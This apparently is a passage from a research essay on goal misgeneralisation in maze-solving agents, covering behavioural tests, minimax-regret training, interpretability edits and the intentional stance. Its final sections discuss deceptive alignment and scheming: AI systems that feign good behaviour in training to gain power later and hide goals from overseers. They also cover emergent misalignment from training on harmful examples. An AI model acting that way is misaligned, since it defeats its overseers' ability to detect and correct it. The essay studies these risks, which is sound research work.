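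That leaves 44% unexplained, and colour channels cannot fully explain the agents' choices. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that consistently picks the line must be responding to its shape or to the other channels. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned both the shape and a favourite colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel contained information about the target. They expected no misgeneralisation. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each object, and the researchers could not explain why.

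They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel, and strongly preferred purple lines. Two agents seemed to ignore blue completely, since they did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one.

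A search through thousands of measurements will turn up some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismissed one apparent case of circular preferences as almost certainly noise. But with 1,000 mazes per test, chance is unlikely to produce a strong preference. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90.

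### Why this undercuts the simplicity explanation

If agents followed colour because it is simpler than shape, they would do so whichever colours the experimenter used. This explanation fitted the original result only because the test happened to use a red line. Replacing the red line with a green one changed many agents' choices, even though it made neither the colour nor the line simpler or more complex to recognise.

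Simplicity also cannot explain the choice between channels. Programs that look for bright pixels in the red channel and in the green channel are equally long and need the same number of parameters. On black backgrounds, where neither channel had a large advantage, which one an agent favoured depended mostly on the random seed. The choice between "first bit" and "second bit" in the small network depended on chance in the same way. Textured backgrounds made objects easier to see in some channels, and agents tended to favour those channels. This fits the idea that networks learn strong features first, whether or not they are simple.

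The results are still consistent with a weaker claim about simplicity. Most agents apparently learned some cue that was good enough rather than the full combination of yellow and line-shaped, and relying on fewer cues may well be simpler. But that claim doesn't predict which cue an agent will use, and the cue determines where the agent goes in the test. The preference for colour may not be general either, since maze agents in a study by Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, generalised more by shape than by colour.

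Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their mazes may have been too uniform for agents to learn anything as general as a shape, and they still expect more complex vision systems to show real preferences between colour and shape. Their results also concern only the line and the gem, so they do not count against the evidence that heading for a fixed corner is simpler than looking for cheese.

### How rare can separating levels be?

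An agent might learn the intended target from only a few levels in which the two targets are apart. In these separating levels, an agent that pursues the proxy can get less reward than one that pursues the intended target. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many separating levels are needed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels are separating. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If 1% of levels are separating, a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce such an agent. Whether it does depends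 on the inductive bias.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret. Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ expects on level $\theta$, and $V^*(\theta)$ the best that any policy could expect there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V^*(\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

where an adversary picks the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ to make the agent's regret as large as possible. If an agent loses 0.9 on every separating level and those levels make up 1% of the total, ordinary training registers an average loss of only 0.009. The adversary would serve nothing but separating levels and raise the loss to 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any distribution of the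 same levels.

Real training methods only approximate the adversary. One method in the study keeps a store of 4,096 levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, trains on levels from the store, and regularly tries new ones as replacements. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

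The researchers tested these methods in three mazes based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third had keys and chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way misgeneralised until about 10% of levels separated the two targets in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the proportion needed varies between environments.

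When 1% of levels in the corner maze separated the two targets, every regret-based method trained agents to go to the cheese, and some methods still worked at lower proportions. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret resisted misgeneralisation in all three mazes at every proportion tested above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. At that proportion, ordinary training under the corner maze's settings would draw only about 16 separating levels among 1.6 million. The agents were evidently able to learn the intended target, but ordinary training had given them too little incentive to learn it.

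Ordinary training in the dish maze was also run for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. With 0.1% separating levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising, but at lower proportions the extra steps helped less and less. Most regret-based methods did better in 200 million steps than ordinary training did in 1.5 billion.

Making the levels as hard as possible doesn't work either, because an adversary that minimises the agent's reward, rather than maximising its regret, tends to choose mazes where the cheese can't be reached. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Maximising regret avoids this problem because regret is zero when even the best policy earns nothing.

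Outside an experiment, however, the best possible reward is usually unknown, so the practical version of these methods instead uses the highest score the agent has achieved on a level. This failed badly in the key maze, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The separating levels there had few chests, so agents rarely achieved a high score by chance, and the estimates probably missed much of the regret. Even the more successful agents did not earn the reward when the cheese was in certain positions.

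The approach also requires that either the level generator or the edits can produce levels that separate the two targets. Otherwise the adversary has none to find. The designer does not have to know what the proxy is, but the reward must be correct in those rare levels.

The dish maze shows again how much the encoding of the input matters. The agent received the position of the cheese as one grid of zeros and ones and the position of the dish as six identical grids, because the researchers wanted to make the dish, which was the proxy, more attractive. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to misgeneralisation even when levels that separated the cheese from the dish were rare. Extra copies made it much more vulnerable.

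A simple calculation for a hypothetical network suggests why. The network adds six dish signals and one cheese signal, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. While the dish and the cheese are together, all seven signals are identical, so their weights receive the same gradient and grow equally. Once the total response is correct, the dish signals account for six sevenths of it. Having six copies of the dish's position therefore makes "go to the dish" much easier to learn, though hardly simpler to state.

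### Designing a fair test

These results suggest several rules for experiments on what an agent has learned to seek.

The test should change one property at a time. In the original line-and-gem test, one object had a new shape and the other a new colour, and the two also differed in visibility. After training an agent on a yellow line, researchers could first offer it a yellow line and a red line, which differ only in colour, and then a yellow line and a yellow gem, which differ only in shape. Tests in which colour and shape conflict should come afterwards and use several colours, since red and green produced different results. To test for simplicity in particular, it helps to include two equally simple targets, such as lines in two different channels. How strongly agents prefer one of these targets to the other shows how much of any preference could come from chance or the encoding.

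Researchers should also check the numbers that reach the network. In the full-size mazes, people saw a red line that was often missing from the agent's input, and they saw yellow as a single colour, although it reached the agent as two separate signals. Researchers should check backgrounds too, because they affect how well an object stands out in each channel.

An agent's competence has to be measured separately from its target. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered the first 100 agents a blue line and a yellow gem, some could no longer navigate properly, and the object a lost agent reaches first is weak evidence of its target. Average step counts can mislead, because an agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest could average 200, worse than random movement, although its median would still be 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead scored their agents on ordinary levels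 and counted how often they reached the proxy on separating levels. High scores on both showed that the agents had kept their skills and were using them to reach the wrong target.

Testing one agent in many mazes does not replace training many agents. The 102 trials with the gem and the red line make the estimate of the tested agent's behaviour more precise, but they cannot show how often a new training run would produce the same preference. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds. However, if three out of three seeds show a preference, that result is still compatible at the 95% level with only 37% of training runs producing it. With 100 unanimous seeds, that lower bound rises to 97%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one agent of a kind that appears once in 500 runs, researchers would have to train about 1,500 agents.

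## When a maze agent can be said to have a goal

An agent that passes all of these checks navigates well and heads for the same target in maze after maze. People naturally say that reaching the target is its goal, but they mean at least three different things by this.

Saying that a maze agent has a goal may mean only that the goal summarizes what the agent does. Early in training, the mouse that Elliott and colleagues studied moved up or left with equal probability. In an open grid this always leads to the top-left corner, so "it goes to the corner" is a fair summary, although the mouse doesn't need to represent a corner to behave this way.

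Saying that a maze agent has a goal may also mean that something inside the agent represents the goal, and that changing this representation would change where the agent goes. A thermostat meets this condition because its dial represents a temperature, and turning the dial changes when the boiler switches off. The strongest claim is that the agent searches internally for actions that achieve the goal, as a chess program does. A thermostat doesn't do this, because it never compares possible actions.

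### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known defence of the behavioural reading in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way.

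Dennett does not count a lectern as having a goal, even though supposing that it wants to stay where it is correctly predicts that it will stay put. The supposed desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and picked the desire to match.

The thermostat is a harder case, because "it wants the room at 68 degrees" does predict something. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, replies that one mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains the same behaviour without reference to a goal. By contrast, an animal looking for food responds to many signals in many different ways, and the common feature of these responses is that they tend to get it food. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses the "unity condition", under which talk of goals is justified when it unifies behaviour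 that no single mechanism explains.

Langosco and colleagues compare heading for a goal with reacting by a fixed rule, which is close to a numerical version of this test. A maze agent would fail the test if a short local rule, such as dead-end filling, accounted for every route it takes. The goal would then be a convenient label for what the rule does.

Predictive success also depends on the situations considered. If the cheese is always in the corner, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the corner" predict every move equally well. A commenter on the forum post *grokking the intentional stance* raises the same problem for arguments about dangerous AI, asking why the stance should be expected to work in a new situation even if it has worked in every one observed so far. Anyone claiming that an agent has a behavioural objective therefore needs to state the range of situations the claim covers,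 and extending it beyond that range needs a separate argument.

Hubinger assumed in his 2019 maze proposal that an agent must search internally to pursue the wrong target competently. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in a reply that year, pointing out that heuristics that look nothing like search can also work well in new mazes. One can still take the intentional stance towards an agent that uses such heuristics and infer a behavioural objective, he wrote, so he did not expect researchers to find the objective by looking inside the network.

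### Cheese in some mazes, the corner in others

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' networks. In the network's training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so each move depends only on the current image.

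With the cheese outside that region, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when

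- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was short
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line.

The first feature mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. An earlier forum post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), gives an example. In one maze the mouse made a detour of four squares to fetch the cheese, but in another, where the cheese was further from the corner, it did not make a detour of two.

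The third feature, straight-line distance to the cheese, is an odd one for a maze agent to use, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. The training method gives less weight to later rewards, so an ideal agent would consider only walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two features. Straight-line and walking distance from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the straight-line effect vanished in three and reversed in one.

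Even saying that the mouse goes to either the cheese or the corner is too simple. In some mazes it went to neither, and according to the forum post, the team at first wrongly dismissed these cases as exceptions.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers (32,768 numbers in all). The researchers looked through the channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose positive values moved with the cheese.

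To check whether the network uses these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40% when they differed. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but the changes when the positions matched suggest they carry something else as well.

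The difference was smaller in another measurement, which averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. The average change was 0.88% with matching cheese positions and 1.26% with random ones. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so the position of the cheese made little difference. The forum post describes these results as somewhat weaker than expected, though an average over all squares can hide a large change at one important junction.

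In the best-known result, the researchers set a single value in channel 55 to +5.5, as though there were cheese at that point, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. One member of the team guessed, without running the statistics, that such edits succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

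To test this more systematically, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to steer the mouse to every square in turn. They measured the average probability per step of taking the direct route. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, an agent completes a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, about 2.6%. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

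### A goal or a belief about location?

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. A reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation, when it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese ought to change that belief but not its desire for cheese.

Several of the team's own results fit the reader's description. For example, the mouse sometimes ignored the place marked by the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. This would be expected if the edit creates the appearance of cheese without changing when the mouse pursues it.

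Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, though not all, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Given these results, the edit looks more like a change to what the network detects than to what it pursues.

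The researchers replied that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally wherever the cheese is. Channel 55 belongs to that part even if it is also called a belief. They added that the channels are not interchangeable copies of one fact, since editing channel 42 affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel may therefore feed a slightly different tendency to go to the cheese.

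In this agent the two descriptions are hard to separate, because its only known use for the cheese's position is to go there. Dennett makes a related point about the thermostat. With a different sensor and valve, its internal states could just as well be about the water level in a tank, and only a richer connection to the world would rule out such readings. A better test would use a mouse that fetches or avoids the cheese depending on a signal in the image, so that it has two uses for the same information. A channel should then change with the signal if it encodes the goal, but not if it encodes the cheese's location.

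Another reader argued that editing a more capable agent's values might give reliable control over it, but editing its beliefs would not, because its plans would depend on those beliefs in complicated ways. The team agreed, and said they cared more about understanding how training produces motivations.

### Does inductive bias only break ties?

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, argues that the mouse's behaviour contradicts a common description of training. In that description, training selects for policies that maximise reward, and inductive bias breaks ties among them. But with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, going to the corner often earns nothing, so "go to the corner" does not maximise reward. Turner says that if reward had absolute priority, the mouse would always go to the cheese, which it doesn't.

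This argument has a gap, because the mouse missed the cheese in test mazes, which the training reward did not cover. The team's plot of success against cheese position shows that the mouse always reached cheese inside the 5 × 5 region. A policy of heading for that region and then fetching any cheese nearby would do well on every training maze and still miss cheese elsewhere. The tie-breaker picture is therefore consistent with this mouse's behavior, as long as the tied candidates are complete policies rather than single targets such as "cheese" and "corner".

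Other experiments support Turner's conclusion better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents kept going to the corner when several per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere, although going to the cheese would have earned more reward. Shah and colleagues' classifiers relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored others that were always right. In both cases, the networks learned the easier solution even though another would have scored better. The free-energy formula for Bayesian learners also allows for this, because it trades accuracy against complexity.

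One reader doubted that anyone holds the tie-breaker view, because it implies that a network that had memorised its training data would nearly always win. The reader may be right, but discussions of goal misgeneralisation often start from a list of targets that earn full reward in training, and that list can leave out the target an agent actually learns.

Turner's alternative is shard theory, in which an agent acquires several goals, each active in situations like those where it led to reward. This fits the mouse's behaviour fairly well. Some of the behaviour would also fit an agent with one fixed set of values that liked both the cheese and the corner and discounted each by walking distance. But such an agent should not accept a four-square detour and refuse a two-square one, or care about straight-line distance.

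### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Mini and colleagues studied one network in depth, while Brown and Young trained many to find out whether an agent's training history predicts its preferences. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with a different combination of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained a copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents with two stages of training.

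They then tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects. The tests added one new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

These agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so nothing in training required their choices to be consistent. To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

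$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences cannot fit this pattern. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over 298 agents, including some that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

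The agents' preferences predict choices that were not used to fit them, a test the lectern could not pass. But consistency alone does not show that the agents represent goals, because an agent that moves towards whatever most strongly activates a few visual filters would also have consistent preferences.

Shape usually outweighed colour, perhaps because each cell here was 16 pixels wide, which made the shapes easy to see. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, mostly preferred crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

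Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new feature, which resembles gradient starvation.

### A small model of how preferences form

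Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has ten hidden numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that records an object's features, and let $w$ be the hidden numbers. The agent's value for the object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a table of numbers, fitted once for all the agents, that determines how easily each feature gains value. The probability of going to a lone object rather than ignoring it is $1/(1+e^{-v})$. Simulated training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ raises this probability until the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is another fitted constant. If it runs to completion, it changes $w$ to

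$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi_g$$

The settings of $w$ that give the new goal the required value form a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto that surface, moving it to the nearest point. This is the smallest change that meets the requirement, so it leaves in place old preferences that don't conflict with the new goal.

A red cross is a goal with two features. The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for "cross" and 4.5 for "red", and $1/\tau$ is about 1.43. For simplicity, we assume all values start at zero and ignore interactions between features. The two features share the required 1.43 in proportion to their strengths, so "cross" gets 0.95 and "red" gets 0.48.

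Suppose the agent has already learned to reach a red diamond, where "diamond" has a strength of 3.5. "Red" then starts at 0.81, so a red cross is only 0.63 short of the required value. "Cross" gets 0.41 of this shortfall and "red" gets 0.21.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
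| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

The third row shows all three effects. The old preference for diamonds remains, the shared preference for red grows, and the new preference for crosses is less than half as strong as it would have been without the first stage. Given a red diamond and a red cross, this agent would still choose the diamond about 55% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only crosses. Restoring the fitted interactions and starting values changes the numbers but not this pattern.

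Fitted to all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of comparisons that were not near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training reached 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that used both goals but not their order reached 87.1%. Brown and Young infer that order has a fairly small effect overall, and that their model may not capture it fully. In the experiments, order made a strong difference only when the goals shared a feature.

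The model also made good predictions for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted only to single-stage agents, its prediction error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess.

These results make it harder to explain an agent's target by simplicity alone. Two agents whose training ends on the same object can have different preferences because one of them learned something else first, even though the object is equally simple in both cases.

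The study used one type of network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, which suits these objects but may not suit more complicated goals. Each agent had only one random seed, so any single agent's preferences could be due to chance, as they often were in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. Averaging over many agents partly makes up for this.

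### From behaviour to mechanism

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent lacks a goal or has the goal but is bad at reaching it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of small grids and asked it to move to a goal square. They also trained classifiers to read the model's own map of the grid from its internal activity.

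If the decoded map puts the goal on the left when it is on the right, a step to the left is a sensible move based on a mistaken belief. The decoded maps were coarse, but they roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the maps.

The behavioural tests alone would have been difficult to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, the key was useless, yet the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. These counts could mean either that the model had acquired a minor goal of collecting keys or that keys distracted it.

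Rodrigues and Kang's results suggested that decoding information from a network does not by itself show that the network uses it. Edits like those of Mini and colleagues are stronger evidence because they change what the agent does. The table lists the claims that each kind of result supports.

| Evidence | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High reward in training | The agent succeeds in mazes like these | Which target it would follow if the candidates came apart |
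| Choices between separated targets | It tends to pursue this target in the range tested | Behaviour outside that range, and the mechanism |
| Scores that predict held-out choices | It has a consistent ranking of these objects | Whether anything inside represents a goal |
| Decoding a location from internal activity | The network contains this information | Whether the network uses it |
| Edits that redirect the agent | The network uses this information to decide where to go | Whether the information is a belief or a goal, and whether there are other routes to the same behaviour |

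This evidence supports saying that the mouse pursues cheese under some conditions and the top-right region under others, and that the cheese channels help determine where it goes. None of the evidence shows that the mouse searches. A network could turn a cheese location into a move by comparing possible routes, but it could also use a fixed calculation that spreads a signal along the corridors. Arghal and colleagues decoded several future moves from their language model before it wrote out any reasoning, but a stored habit can also produce a sequence of moves.

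To show that the agent searches, researchers would need to find internal states that represent alternative actions and their predicted results. They could then make the predicted result of the agent's preferred action worse, without changing the agent's goal or map, and see whether the agent switches to the next best action.

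## From simplicity to the goals of advanced systems

Some AI safety researchers use simplicity bias to argue that training could give advanced AI systems goals their developers never intended, and that these systems would hide the fact by behaving well. Carlsmith calls a system a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Evan Hubinger's term for much the same thing is "deceptive alignment". In a 2022 talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that gradient descent will produce it by default. The argument has four premises:

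1. Many different goals would lead an advanced system to behave equally well in training.
2. Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, gradient descent favours the simpler ones.
3. Some unintended goals, combined with reasoning about training, are simpler than the intended goal.
4. This advantage outweighs the cost of the extra reasoning, and the path of training does not cancel it.

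Hubinger gives two versions of the argument because path dependence might be low or high. If it is low, training runs end in essentially the same solution whatever happens along the way, and properties such as simplicity and speed determine which solution that is. The four premises describe this version. If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which changes gradient descent can most easily make to the network at each stage. Hubinger thought low path dependence was slightly more likely but that both were plausible.

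### Many goals, one behaviour

In the maze experiments, the cheese and the corner were in the same place until the experimenters moved the cheese. Hubinger assumes that developers of advanced systems will test for such coincidences so thoroughly that a system can succeed only by understanding exactly what they want. Crude proxies such as "go right" would then fail. But a system can understand what its developers want without sharing their goals.

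Hubinger explains this with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but follows it because he is afraid of hell. Similarly, a network could contain the intended goal itself, or a "pointer" to whatever its developers want. Or it could have an unrelated long-term goal and be able to work out that misbehaving in training would put that goal at risk.

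A system like Pascal could want paperclips, stamps or gold coins and behave identically in training. Adding more varied training levels would not expose it, since it would give the desired answer on all of them. Its behavior could reveal its goal only in situations where it concludes that it can safely stop pretending. Hubinger expects developers could catch some early schemers by staging such situations, but training a system on the results might only make it more careful about when to misbehave.

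Experiments support the first premise in small agents, trained where going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward. For schemers, the premise rests on reasoning about systems that know they are in training and plan far ahead. Carlsmith doubts two steps of this reasoning. The first is that training will produce a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards the system. A schemer needs such a goal, and Carlsmith considers this assumption one of the weaker parts of the argument. The second is that good behaviour will protect the goal. If a schemer acts the same way whatever its goal is, rewarding its actions doesn't keep the goal from changing, and other pressures in training could make it drift.

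*Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton, 2023) lists four properties that a system would need to become deceptive in this way, starting with goal-directed behaviour. Each further requirement makes the premise less likely to hold, although advanced systems might acquire several of the properties together.

### Counting goals

Another argument goes from the first premise to the conclusion without appealing to simplicity. Very many goals could motivate scheming, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well in training and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith sets out this counting argument but puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously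 unless something known about training counts against it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so a training set of 992 examples leaves

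$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$$

functions that fit. Almost all of these are wrong on nearly every other pair, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Networks that fail to generalise also exist. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but do badly on other data. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

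Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. In the two-bit task, AND is as likely as "first bit" if one counts rules, but half as likely if one counts a single neuron's weight settings.

Hubinger replied in the essay's comments that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions. A function with a short description leaves more of a fixed-length program free to vary, so more programs compute it. Suppose programs are 20,000 bits long and addition takes 200 of those bits. Storing the 992 training sums takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves about 6,000 to determine the outputs for other inputs. Programs that add then outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of roughly $2^{14{,}000}$.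 With this way of counting, the same reasoning correctly predicts that networks generalise.

One commenter concluded that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A list of all possible goals is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and for the same reason "pick any goal" is a shorter instruction than "pick helpfulness". Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity sets each candidate's weight. It seems to add very little. The corrected counting argument is a simplicity argument, so it depends on the second and third premises after all.

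Carlsmith defended the looser version with an example. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should take seriously the idea that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. That remains reasonable even if a similar guess about his hobbies turned out to be wrong. This is a fair defence of treating scheming as a possibility. But *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that the inference holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome, so evidence about what training favours should quickly replace the count.

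### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Most experiments on the second premise used small networks, and the measure of simplicity that predicted the outcome varied from task to task. Some newer evidence comes from large language models. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026, that training a language model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

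The training data in these experiments fit two solutions. A model could behave badly only on the kind of task it was trained on, or it could behave badly in general. Only questions outside the training topic can distinguish the two, and the models often behaved badly on those questions too.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why. They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow solution at all. As they explain in a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising changes to their behaviour on other subjects. In outline, the loss was

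$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta D$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's answers on other subjects have moved from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The narrow solution was therefore available, but it took an extra penalty to make training find it.

The researchers then compared the two solutions directly for three kinds of change to a model. The smallest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were sets of extra weights, a small one called a rank-1 adapter and a larger one called a rank-32 adapter. They found the general solution "measurably more stable and more efficient". A more stable solution better survives disturbances to the learned weights, and a more efficient one reduces the loss further for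 a change of a given size.

One reader of the forum post could easily see why "be evil" might be simpler than "be normal, but give bad medical advice", but was surprised that it also performed better on the medical training examples. Another reader suggested that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. Suppose a model that always behaves badly gives the bad training answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. A narrow model does the same on 99% of medical questions, but mistakes the remaining 1% for ordinary questions and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.1%. The loss on each of these mistakes is 6.9, which raises the average loss by about 9%. The model that always behaves badly avoids this extra loss because it doesn't have to recognise medical questions.

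On this explanation, the model learns the general solution because it has one condition fewer and is simpler in that sense. But it is simple only for a model that already has suitable concepts. A language model has been trained on text about villains, bad advisers and harmful instructions, so a small change may be enough to make it act like a villain. For a network with random weights, villainous answers to every kind of question would be a very complicated function to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues' notion of accessibility fits this case better than program length does, because it takes existing knowledge into account.

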